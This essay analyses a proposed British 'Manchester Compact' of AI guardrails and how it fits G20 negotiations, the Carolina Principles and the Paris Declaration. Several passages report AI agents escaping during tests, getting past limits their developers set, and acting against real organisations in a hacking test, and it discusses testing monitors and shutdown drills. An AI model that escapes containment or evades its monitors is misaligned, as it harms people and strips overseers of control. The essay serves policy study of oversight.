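Trump had called the warnings of an existential threat a hoax, which implies that someone knew they were false. A sceptic could say that AI companies benefit from describing their products as frighteningly powerful. The charge does not fit the evidence about break-ins very well, because OpenAI's disclosures invited questions from parliaments and regulators, and the Australian prime minister had no AI product to sell. However, Trump was talking about human extinction, and none of the incidents came close to that. Hubinger's estimate and Trump's dismissal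 are both judgements about something that has not happened, and a break-in at Hugging Face cannot settle which is right.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, makes the more practical objection that governments should regulate actual harm and leave hypothetical harm alone. His argument has considerable merit, because a regulator can investigate actual harm, measure it and check whether a rule has reduced it. There is no limit to the number of hypothetical harms, and rules against them can delay real benefits, such as the faster cancer diagnosis that Burnham praised at the UN.

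Dhar and Sedoc of New York University reach a partly similar position from their experience of building a system of AI agents that values companies. They think firm guarantees from the technology itself are practically impossible, and would put guardrails around the use of AI and its consequences. Unlike a strict reading of Huang's principle, their proposal covers foreseeable harm as well as harm that has already occurred. It suits a bank or a hospital that has chosen to use an AI system for a particular job. It does less about agents that escape during testing, as happened in July, because the harm comes before any customer has used the product.

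Others reply that the harm is no longer hypothetical. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the case for regulation relied on imagined future abilities in 2024, when the best systems could barely search the web on their own, but that those abilities have since arrived. Ritchie's main example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which uncovered thousands of previously unknown security flaws. The ability to find flaws is not itself a harm, and finding a flaw also allows someone to fix it. The NCSC's report of rising attacks is better evidence of harm, because it concerns damage to organisations.

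By December, then, Huang's principle would itself have supported some regulation of AI in cyber-attacks, and probably of the way companies contain their agents. It still counts against rules aimed at recursive self-improvement, which has not happened. The usual reply is that waiting for proof makes sense only if people can still act once they have it, which might not be possible with a system that nobody can stop. But that reasoning could justify almost any restriction on almost any technology, unless the danger is also shown to be reasonably likely. De Zoete and Burnikell described themselves as highly uncertain. Their uncertainty is a weaker reason to stop development than to require companies to report incidents and let outsiders test their models. The case for those requirements is fairly strong, because they cost relatively little and would help to show who is right.

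## The standards: from one phrase to the Manchester Compact

In New York, Burnham wanted principles and standards "to ensure the transparency and access we need". On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and divided it into four guardrails. These are clearer than the September phrase but, on their own, still too general for an inspector to judge whether an AI company meets them.

### Principles, standards, laws and treaties

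A principle is a general aim that governments endorse without settling how to meet it. Burnham's core principle, for example, is that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Most governments could sign it immediately, because signing would not oblige them to do anything specific.

A technical standard is specific enough for someone to check whether a developer has met it. In 2023 the international bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations should manage the AI they build or use. An auditor can certify that a company complies with it. Standards like this are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

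A national law binds the people and companies within a country's jurisdiction, usually with penalties. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will become one if Parliament passes it. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the bill would toughen the rules for essential services such as health and energy, set a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks, and increase fines.

A treaty binds governments to one another, and each must then carry it out at home. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which Britain signed in 2024, commits the governments that join it to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Hits Radio reported that Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, called in September for a treaty to pause work on superintelligent AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety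 and security, which it hopes Britain can achieve during its G20 year.

Voluntary good practice can become a formal standard, which a law can then require companies to follow. On 12 October, following up Burnham's UN pledge, the AI Security Institute said it planned to work with developers on best practice that could "later inform formal technical standards", but was "not seeking to mandate requirements". Burnham could therefore end up with standards that are technically demanding but not binding in any country until that country legislates.

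### What Burnham proposed on 30 November

The four guardrails, in wording close to the government's own, are:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public are informed.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
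4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and out of the reach of bad actors.

Burnham was modest about the standards in front of MPs. In the transcript that Byrne published, he calls them "four principles" and "the start of a conversation about global guardrails". He said that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom and credited the word "guardrails" to Trump, a sensible choice given that he needs Trump's government to accept them. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) notes that the Compact is a proposal and that no other government has yet agreed to it.

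The Compact so far supplies the principles in "principles and standards", and Burnham has given the job of standards to the AI Security Institute (AISI). The word "access" disappeared between September and November. None of the four guardrails mentions it, although independent experts cannot check much without access to models, records and staff. It may be implied, but access is also the most sensitive thing a government can ask of an AI company, and a text that leaves it out is easier to sign.

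### Human intervention when AI goes wrong

Burnham told MPs that there had to be "control at every level". Most of the work would fall to developers, and some to the businesses that let AI agents into their own systems.

The first half of this guardrail, that AI does what people want, cannot be a standard yet. AISI had just told Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure it, so an honest inspector would have to fail every frontier model. It is also somewhat unclear who "people" are, since a model that helps a criminal break into a bank is doing what its user wants.

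The second half is more promising, because testers can measure whether people notice a problem and stop it. Two days after Burnham's appearance, AISI published a primer, *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), which defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor might catch a mistake, or an attempt to do something unauthorised, and then trigger an automatic safeguard or call in a person.

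A checkable version might use drills in which testers have an agent attempt forbidden actions without warning the people on duty. The testers would count how many attempts the monitors caught and time how long someone took to shut the agent down. The standard would set a minimum share of attempts caught and a maximum shutdown time, and would require the company to name a person with authority to stop the system. AISI has already begun attacking AI companies' internal monitors to find their weaknesses, so the idea is practical. Choosing the pass mark would be harder. The institute describes many monitoring techniques as new and poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops, so a mark that G20 leaders set in 2027 might mean little a year later.

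Britain has already signed a more specific text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published. It signed on 9 November with eight other countries and nine companies. The developers among them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, committed to building mechanisms for shutting down model operations within their control, even during training and internal use.

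Neither text specifies who decides that a model must be stopped. If a company decides alone, it has to judge its own product while its rivals carry on. Governments need legal power to make that decision, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment as one of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

### Risk disclosure and incident reporting

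Burnham wants developers to report incidents "rapidly", which could mean an hour or a month. The deadline is only one of the missing details. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 paper of that title, drew on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and set out seven things that the designer of a reporting system has to decide:

- what the system is for
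- who sends the reports and who receives them
- which types of incident count
- whether harm must have happened already
- how to enforce reporting
- whether those reporting can stay anonymous
- what happens after a report

Burnham has said that developers would send the reports and has broadly identified governments as the recipients. The rest is open.

The choice about harm may matter most. A definition in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to harm such as injury, damage to property or disruption to critical infrastructure. Under that definition, a company would have nothing to report if an agent escaped from a test and an engineer happened to catch it before it reached anyone. A government worried about loss of control would want to hear about that near miss. A good standard would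 cover near misses, with a threshold high enough to keep trivial reports from overwhelming officials.

The Future Society (2026), a non-profit that organised a roundtable on the subject in Athens, found that definitions of AI incidents were inconsistent and that people detected incidents too late. A 24-hour reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers a problem does little good if the discovery takes three months. A standard on reporting would therefore have to include some duty for companies to look for incidents.

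Disclosing risks before anything goes wrong is a separate task. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Companies sometimes have good reason to redact, since a full account of a weakness can help an attacker. The usual answer is to give a government body the full version and the public a shorter one. Burnham's guardrail doesn't distinguish between what "governments and the public" should see. It also omits whistleblowers, who may be the only source when a company hides a problem, although the Paris Declaration did promise them confidential channels.

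### Independent safety checks

The official version of the third guardrail refers only to independent experts. In committee, Burnham added that they could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", which would go much further. Embedded experts could see failed experiments and internal logs and talk to staff, whereas outside testers may see only a nearly finished model.

But people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to think like them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for auditors. Those who work in-house, or alongside the company's staff, create less of a security risk than fully outsourced ones, but raise more doubts about their independence. Technical information such as logs and code allows better checks than paperwork, but each extra person who sees it increases the risk of a leak.

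To make this guardrail checkable, governments would have to settle who chooses and pays the experts, what the experts can access and when, whether they can publish without the company's permission, and what they are checking. Burnham said the experts should check whether developers are managing risks effectively, which sounds like an audit of the company. A well-run company can still produce a dangerous model, so somebody has to test the model too.

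AISI is an obvious candidate to do some of the testing, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries and to the companies. However, its access to models is still voluntary, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that this voluntary arrangement has been under threat.

There is at least a shared technical starting point. In July an international network of AI institutes completed its first guidance on best practice in testing, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network includes eight of the G20's 21 members, among them the United States, Japan and the EU. China, India and Brazil are not members, so Britain would be asking them to accept methods they did not help write.

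The American government is moving faster than the G20 could. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that the White House's AI task force expects leading developers to arrange third-party evaluation by 31 December 2026 and to have independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. The consequences of missing these dates are unknown. Still, by the time the G20 votes on a text, the American companies may have chosen their evaluators and become used to a system that Washington designed. Britain could build on that system but would have trouble replacing it.

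### Safeguards against misuse

Accounts differ most on the fourth guardrail. EconoTimes describes it as "safeguards against misuse", while Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) describes it as directing technological development towards "beneficial applications". Both are fair summaries because the official text contains both ideas. Burnham called it an "AI for good" principle, then talked about keeping models away from bad actors.

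The two ideas lead to different duties. To prevent misuse, a developer might verify the identity of customers who want advanced hacking or biology tools, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and watch for suspicious use. Testers can check all of this, for instance by measuring how long they need to get past the refusals. Directing AI towards science and medicine is more like industrial policy. Governments could fund it, but it is hard to see how a company would pass or fail such a standard, or why a firm that makes accounting software should have to work on either.

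A pollster could measure public confidence, but people can be confident in an unsafe product. G20 members, including Russia, would not easily agree on who the bad actors are.

Before the Compact, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that presented itself as a leader while struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. By the end of November Burnham had partly answered this criticism by putting loss of control and recursive self-improvement first, but the broad fourth guardrail makes the list of risks long again.

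### An incident that crosses a border

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes and copies patient records from a British hospital. Australia disclosed a similar case in September.

The hospital may notice first. It can see that someone has broken in, but it probably can't tell that the intruder was an AI agent or whose agent it was. The company could learn both from its logs, but it may not know that it has a problem. Several existing or proposed arrangements are relevant to what happens next.

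| Arrangement | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law) | Essential services and others within its scope | 24 hours for serious attacks |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that have signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Paris Declaration | Companies and governments that have signed it | None |
| Manchester Compact (proposal) | Developers | None |

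None of them reliably gets the company's logs to the British authorities. The bill would cover the hospital's report. The EU's code has the most detailed rules for developers, but Britain is outside the EU. Under the code, the company sends updates every four weeks after its first report, and a final account within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The Paris Declaration comes closest to the case. Its signatories saw value in companies and governments sharing timely information on serious incidents, but they went no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and the American government did not sign.

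A version of the Compact that worked for the hospital might go like this:

1. The company stops the agent, preserves the logs and, within 24 hours of discovering the break-in, notifies the American and British authorities on the same form.
2. The British authority matches this with the hospital's report and warns anyone else the agent may have reached.
3. Within about two weeks, the company explains the chain of events, the model's part in it and what it has changed.
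4. Independent experts check the explanation and the fix before the company resumes that kind of test.
5. The two governments publish whatever would not help an attacker.

Notifying both governments at once is important because, if the company told only Washington, the hospital would have to wait for American officials to pass the news on, and they might have reasons to delay.

AISI's incident in August shows that an organisation can follow something like this sequence. After AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations during a hacking test, it disclosed the incident and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI then made with help from the National Cyber Security Centre: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. By 1 October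 it could resume most of the work. But AISI judged for itself when it was ready, and a company losing ground to competitors every week has a much stronger incentive to declare the problem fixed.

The hospital might also want compensation, which none of the four guardrails covers. In Paris, governments acknowledged that the law should make clear who is responsible for "large-scale damages", including across borders, but harm to one hospital's records may not count as large-scale.

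### Models used only inside the company

Frontier developers use their newest models before anyone outside the company can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) puts this period at weeks or months and cites Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which staff had for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

The first three guardrails could all apply to such a model, but only if the standards say when the guardrails take effect. Rules that start at public release would miss recursive self-improvement, the danger Burnham stressed on 30 November, so he presumably means to cover internal use. The published guardrails do not mention internal use, but the Paris Declaration does.

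A better starting point would be when staff first give a new model access to the company's code or computing power. Embedded experts would be particularly useful here, because the public cannot report problems with a model it has never heard of. The companies would probably resist, understandably, because an unreleased model is among their most valuable secrets. The fourth guardrail adds less, although employees can misuse a model and spies can steal one.

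### Models that anyone can download

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot watch what they do with it or switch their copies off. The Paris signatories allowed for this by limiting their promise on shutdown to operations "within their control". Incident reporting is also harder, because the developer may learn of an attack from the newspapers.

Open models, however, are easier to check independently, because testers don't need anyone's permission. Governments can also learn from tests of closed models what everyone will be able to download a few months later.

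The fourth guardrail is hard to reconcile with open weights. Burnham told MPs that developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". Taken literally, that rules out publishing the weights of any sufficiently dangerous model. Three weeks earlier in Paris, Britain had signed a text with a different position, which was to address the removal of safeguards while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. Hugging Face and Mistral AI, whose businesses rely on open models, also signed it.

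A middle way may be for developers to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less to unlock. When AISI tested this on open-weight protein models, it worked and did little damage to other abilities, but further training might undo it. If the same is true of general-purpose models, the G20 would have to choose between accepting some misuse and asking developers not to release certain models. Britain has not said which it prefers.

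### The timetable and the AI companies

The Prime Minister's Office promised that AISI would publish details of "new international standards for discussion" before the Miami summit in December. As of 6 December, they do not appear to have been published. The monitorability primer of 2 December covers some of the same material, but it is an introduction and contains no requirements. Governments have little time to prepare if they are to discuss the details in Miami, but Britain also formally takes over the presidency at the summit, and Burnham may expect only a first exchange of views on the standards.

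Burnham's target of November 2027 for agreeing the Compact leaves eleven months for negotiation. That is a short time to reach an international agreement, but AI can change considerably in that period. According to Business Quarter, he accepted that governments might therefore have to start putting safeguards in place before the summit, but there is no public plan for how they would do so.

He has also been consulting the companies. On Saturday 28 November he spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sir Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace, and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in the following days. When Byrne asked him whether the companies would go along with his principles, Burnham replied that some people in the industry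 had become worried themselves and thought intervention was needed.

A company can worry about AI without consenting to the guardrails, but several have also made public commitments close to them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that signed the Dumfries House Principles in early December, after two months of talks that King Charles had started. LaCasse reports that the ten principles include human control and AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", and that it is unclear whether they bind anyone. Google's signature is useful to Burnham because the company's name is missing from the Paris Declaration.

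OpenAI has been the most explicit about rules. The day before Burnham's UN speech, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared protocols for reporting incidents. This is close to what Burnham wants, except that one section is headed "The United States should lead". In a separate statement, OpenAI wrote that AI which speeds up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and clear incident-reporting rules. Large companies can usually afford such rules more easily than small ones, so OpenAI's support is partly self-interested. Still, Burnham can point out that one of the most important developers has asked for binding versions of his second and third guardrails.

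### Chatham House's advice

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the foreign-affairs institute Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control if it gets the United States and China on board. That condition is hard to dispute, since the developers are in those countries. But it is in tension with the advice to be more precise, because each deadline or right of access that would make the Compact checkable is another term Washington or Beijing could refuse.

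One way out of the deadlock is to do the technical work first. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026) considers how a crisis might lead to global coordination and how governments could prepare for one. If the paper is right that a crisis can break the deadlock, a reporting form, a list of contacts and an agreed definition of a serious incident would be worth having even if they were voluntary at first, because governments in a hurry tend to adopt whatever is already drafted. The weakness of this approach is that by the time a crisis comes, it may be too late to learn from it.

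### The Future of Life Institute's alternative

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, wants much more than this. Two days after Burnham's UN speech, its president set out four things that every country should do immediately. As Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, lists them, they are:

- licensing, under which companies must guarantee that a system is controllable and safe before they develop it and again before they release it
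- legal liability for companies, and criminal liability for executives, when their systems cause significant harm
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, recursive self-improvement in particular
- exclusion from the market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements

Aguirre argues that the companies have already lost control of their products and cannot regulate themselves, so governments should treat them like any other dangerous industry. He would make developers prove safety first, whereas Burnham would let development continue while experts watch it.

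Taken literally, the licensing demand would prevent a regulator from licensing any frontier system, because no company can honestly guarantee control with today's methods. Some supporters would be happy with that result. Others might settle for a licence based on strong evidence, which would bring the proposal much closer to Burnham's third guardrail with a legal penalty attached.

A halt to recursive self-improvement would be hard to define. Leading companies already use AI in their research, so a ban would have to draw a line somewhere between a programmer's assistant and a model that designs its successor alone. To tell whether a company had crossed that line, inspectors would need the disclosure and independent checks that Burnham is proposing, so the Compact could be a first step towards a halt as well as an alternative to one.

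Liability is the easiest of the four to defend. It gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring officials to predict every danger, and it would give the hospital in the earlier example someone to claim against. It works less well for the worst cases, where the damage could exceed what a company could pay.

Aguirre's strongest point against the Compact is that Burnham's four guardrails set no consequence for a developer that refuses to report an incident or let an expert in. A country can respond by excluding the developer from its market, without waiting for the G20. But if Britain did this alone, its businesses and public services would lose tools that their competitors kept, and AISI might lose the early access that companies now give it by choice. The threat would be far more credible if the EU or a large group of G20 members made it.

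## What the G20 can deliver, and what it had already agreed

G20 leaders adopt texts by consensus, not by vote, so Burnham needs every other member to accept the Manchester Compact or at least not object to it. Even if adopted, the compact would be a political promise that no court could enforce.

### How the G20 reaches agreement

G20 leaders settle fairly little at the summit. Working groups of officials draft text on particular subjects, and ministers negotiate it at meetings during the year. The leaders' personal negotiators, called sherpas, then assemble the final declaration. Only the hardest disputes should remain when the leaders meet.

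The G20 has no staff of its own, so the country in the chair organises all this. The previous and next hosts support it, and the three together are called the troika, according to NextBillion's *G20 South Africa 2025*. *G20 Summits*, a list kept by the University of Toronto's G20 Research Group, shows South Korea as the host for 2028, so the troika in Britain's year will be the United States, Britain and South Korea. American officials will stay involved throughout 2027, whatever they think of Britain's plans. South Korea is a more promising partner for Burnham, because it hosted the AI summit that followed Bletchley and could continue any work left unfinished at Manchester.

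The American presidency shows how much a chair can do alone. In *America Welcomes a New G20*, Rubio (2025), the US secretary of state, limited the agenda to three themes, including the removal of regulatory burdens, and the working groups to four. He also invited Poland, a non-member, and refused to invite South Africa, a member. Burnham can use the same control to put AI first on the agenda, as he has promised, and to give it a working group.

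The chair cannot make anyone agree. A host without consensus can publish a chair's statement, which gives its own account of a meeting and commits nobody else. South Africa's task force on AI ended its work this way in September 2025. A typical sentence in the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025) begins "The meeting encouraged", which doesn't identify who did the encouraging. If the negotiations failed, Britain could publish the Compact in the same form, but it would commit only Britain, despite the G20 heading.

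Consensus also depends on which members take part. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and the other leaders adopted a declaration without it, as SAIIA's *The UK Should Be the G20’s Bridge Builder* recounts. A year later the Americans left out South Africa. Izvestia Ukraine's *Британія виключила участь птн в саміті G20 у Манчестері* (2026) reports that Burnham said in November he would not invite Vladimir Putin to Manchester, though lower-ranking Russian officials could attend, and that he hoped to see Xi Jinping there. If those officials attended, Russia could still object during the negotiations. Excluding an awkward member makes a text easier to agree but less valuable, and a deal on frontier AI without the United States or China would leave out most of the developers.

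### The calendar to November 2027

| Date | Meeting | What it means for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 September 2026 | Innovation ministers, Chapel Hill, North Carolina | Ministers agreed the Carolina Principles |
| 14–15 December 2026 | Leaders' summit, Miami | Leaders are due to adopt the principles |
| 27–28 November 2027 | Leaders' summit, Manchester | Burnham's target for the Manchester Compact |

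The Miami dates come from the US Treasury. The Manchester dates come from the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026), which also announces events around the United Kingdom during the year, without dates. Britain takes over the presidency at the Miami summit, although Focus 2030's *G7 and G20 Agendas*, an unofficial calendar, gives the start as 1 January. Burnham has about eleven months in either case.

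That is less time than it sounds. The United States took over the presidency on 1 December 2025 and planned its first sherpa meeting for two weeks later, according to the Office of the Spokesperson's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025). The Carolina Principles, which require very little of anyone, still took until September. The sherpas' third meeting was not due until early October. The G20 Research Group's *Road to the 2026 Miami Summit* (2026) shows most of the year's ministerial meetings falling between the end of August and the end of October. If Britain follows a similar schedule, its negotiators will need a nearly finished text by the end of the summer, about eight months after Miami.

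### Seven years of agreeing about AI

The G20 first agreed a text on AI in June 2019, when ministers meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, adopted the G20 AI Principles. They took the wording from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that had completed its own principles a month earlier. The G20's adoption gave the principles much wider support, because China, Russia and India do not belong to the OECD. Under the principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it.

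Some of this already overlaps with Burnham's proposals. The 2019 text includes safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination", and its safety principle applies throughout an AI system's life and covers foreseeable misuse. Burnham could reasonably present his core principle, that humans must always retain control, as a firmer version of something every member accepted during Trump's first term.

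Leaders reaffirmed the principles at New Delhi in 2023 and promised a "pro-innovation" approach to governing AI that would make the most of its benefits and take account of its risks. Both the EU, which was then finishing a detailed AI law, and the United States, which had no comparable law, could claim to be keeping that promise.

This makes it hard to know whether G20 commitments work. The G20 has no inspectors. The closest substitute is a group of University of Toronto researchers who grade selected promises after each summit. They give a member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, then average the grades. The method is sensible, but a grade for a vague promise isn't very informative. A government that publishes a strategy mentioning both innovation and risk has done much of what the New Delhi sentence requires. If the G20 adopted the Compact as four general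 guardrails, the researchers would have the same difficulty in 2028.

The Johannesburg declaration of 2025 made responsible AI governance a priority, but without American support. G20 members have been able to agree on AI when the wording was broad enough to let them continue much as before, and none of these texts obliges AI companies to do anything.

### The Carolina Principles

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, hosted the innovation ministers in Chapel Hill. The ministers agreed the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which has 24 points covering a technology's path from the laboratory to the market. Most have nothing to do with safety. The ministers agreed that governments should fund basic research, simplify grant applications, buy new technology for public services and let companies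 test it in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with exemptions from some rules.

The points that matter most for Burnham are in the last part, on adoption. Ministers aim to:

- apply existing rules for each sector to new technologies, "where appropriate"
- keep any new regulation to problems that existing law cannot adequately address
- promote standards that specify an outcome and leave the method open, international standards included
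- consider the cost of delaying or forgoing a technology when they decide how to regulate it
- promote international cooperation that is voluntary

Under a sector-based approach, a medicines regulator would deal with AI that designs drugs and a financial regulator with AI that approves loans. The case for this is good, since each regulator knows its field and already has powers to enforce its rules. It is also fair to consider the harm caused by delay, since some patients will suffer if a hospital waits two years for a tool that detects cancer earlier. Ministers did not ask for a matching estimate of the harm caused by adopting something too early, though they did refer to weighing risks against opportunities.

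The text does not ban new AI regulators, although much of the coverage suggested that it did. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg report, describes the document as a call to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The document refers only to "emerging technologies", not AI, and does not mention new bodies. The idea probably came from what Washington wanted beforehand. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) reported a White House official's position that the G20 should set up no new institutions for AI, and Canada's intention to argue for a balance between innovation and safety. Perhaps the negotiators dropped the request, or perhaps the Americans decided that a preference for existing rules would have the same effect and attract less attention.

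The text of the G20 principles does not include a preference for rules aimed at demonstrated rather than hypothetical harm, although TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that it does. Jensen Huang argued for that preference when he spoke to reporters at the same meeting. The difference helps Burnham, because the ministers' wording allows new rules wherever existing law leaves a gap, while Huang's standard would exclude a rule against recursive self-improvement.

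Ministers also issued a longer statement that does discuss AI, mostly as a means to better public services, skilled jobs and easier trade. It acknowledges the 2019 principles and supports a voluntary "AI Prosperity Compact" on training workers. Burnham's will therefore be the second AI compact in two years. In the section on standards, the ministers affirm that consumers will determine which models best meet their needs "through free market competition". Neither document deals with loss of control, AI incidents or independent evaluation of frontier models. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, endorsed the results but told Bloomberg afterwards that governments also needed to prepare together for threats such as the recent attacks by rogue AI models.

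### Who endorsed them

Lutnick announced that "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The Star reports that China and Russia were among them. The number is a little puzzling, because the G20 has 21 members and Washington had decided not to invite South Africa. Both documents were issued on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", which would be consistent with a member being absent. It is safer to call this a consensus of the governments present than of the whole G20.

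Britain was one of them. On 4 September its government published the ministers' statement, G20 (2026), describing it as an agreement between the ministers who met in North Carolina. In it, they aim to build national policies "informed by" the Carolina Principles. Burnham called for a single set of global standards less than three weeks later.

Burnham's speech did not contradict what Britain had just accepted, but it favoured a different approach. The ministers in Chapel Hill wanted each country to make its own policy and to "preserve national sovereignty" over new technologies, though they left room for international discussion. A single set of standards could respect that sovereignty if each country chose to adopt it, but not if the G20 tried to decide for them. The principles are not binding, and ministers said that members should apply them flexibly, so Britain is free to argue for more.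 Burnham will probably endorse the principles himself in Miami, and Britain will have to make its case soon afterwards.

Kratsios's defence of the principles is harder for Burnham to answer than any particular clause. Kratsios argued that governments should not treat every emerging technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem", because the same questions about investment, rules and public trust keep coming back. Ministers adopted much the same reasoning in their opening paragraphs. That reasoning is right about most technologies, and probably about most uses of AI, so Burnham has to show that frontier AI is an exception. His best evidence is that agents alarmed people in the summer by getting past limits their own developers had set, a problem that regulators of cars, medicines and banks have little experience of.

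### The guardrails against the principles

Burnham's guardrail on openness about risks and incidents is probably the easiest of his four to reconcile with the Carolina Principles. Ministers have already endorsed voluntary cooperation and the sharing of good practice, and a reporting scheme could begin on that basis. Companies could also report incidents without delaying their products. Compulsory reporting would be harder to agree. Ministers want new rules to fill gaps "rather than duplicating existing protections", and a company that already reports cyber-attacks under national law could fairly object to reporting them twice. Britain would have to limit the duty to incidents that existing schemes don't cover, such as an agent escaping during a test without harming anyone.

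The guardrail on human intervention fits ministers' stated preference for standards that specify a result and let each company choose its own method. Such a standard could require staff to detect and stop a misbehaving agent within a set time. The guardrail fits the principles' sector-based approach much less well. A general-purpose model has no sector before its release, so hospital and bank inspectors have no reason to examine it. The American text is about governing the "use" of technologies, but Burnham's greatest worry, AI that builds its own successor, could happen without any customers using the AI. He can answer that ministers allowed new rules for exactly this kind of gap, which is a good argument only if the other governments accept that the danger is real.

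Independent checks are the most difficult. A serious evaluation takes time, and if a developer must wait for the result before releasing a model, the United States can quote an agreed text to object to the delay. Experts working inside AI companies would also see the companies' most valuable secrets, and the same ministers stressed "robust IP protection and trade secret protections". But the ministers also encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI", which is a good deal of what the AI Security Institute does. Britain could start with shared testing methods and leave the question of who must submit to a test until later. Washington would have some trouble opposing outside evaluation itself, since it expects its own leading developers to arrange it. It would more likely object to foreigners deciding what the evaluation covers.

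The last guardrail combines an aim that the Carolina Principles support, using AI for science and medicine, with one that partly conflicts with them, keeping powerful models from bad actors. Nobody in Chapel Hill would have objected to the first, but members have just agreed to "promote access to secure and trustworthy AI models", which makes the second harder. In New York, Burnham used "access" to mean what governments need in order to prepare, whereas the ministers meant getting models to people who will use them. "Secure" leaves room for restrictions on dangerous models, but a country without frontier developers may suspect that such restrictions will mostly keep the best models from its own companies.

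Burnham could therefore offer the Compact as an addition to the Carolina Principles, covering a gap they allow for, without asking anyone to abandon a text they have just adopted. But as an addition, it would almost certainly have to be voluntary.

### Gordon Brown's London summit

Britain last chaired the G20 in 2009, when Gordon Brown hosted its leaders in London on 2 April and Burnham sat in his cabinet. That summit is the most encouraging precedent for what Burnham wants, because the G20 quickly reached a difficult agreement and carried out much of it. The Cabinet Office recalls the summit for its pledge of an additional $1.1 trillion to help the world economy through the financial crisis, but its promises on financial regulation are a closer comparison with AI.

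Leaders agreed to extend supervision to every institution and market important enough to threaten the whole financial system, including, for the first time, large hedge funds. They wanted banks, once the recovery was secure, to hold more and better capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses). They also agreed to supervise credit rating agencies, endorse principles on bankers' pay and act against tax havens. They handed much of the work, including writing the detailed rules, to specialist bodies.

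| Promise in London | Who carried it out | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for risks across the financial system | Financial Stability Board, working with the International Monetary Fund | Regular monitoring, and reviews of members by their peers |
| Strengthen bank capital | Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | The Basel III standards, published in December 2010 |
| Supervise credit rating agencies | National and EU regulators, using an international code | New laws in the EU and the United States |
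| Act against tax havens | A global forum hosted by the OECD | Reviews of whether countries exchange tax information |

The Financial Stability Board was the only new name on this list, and it was a larger, stronger version of a forum founded in 1999. The Basel Committee had existed since 1974. The G20 had grown out of the earlier Asian financial crisis, according to Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT. So officials who had known each other for years could turn the leaders' promises into rules.

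Frontier AI has nothing as well established. The international network of AI institutes is the best candidate, but most G20 members, including China, do not belong to it. If Britain pushed for a stronger body, it would be asking the G20 to do what Washington most wanted it to avoid.

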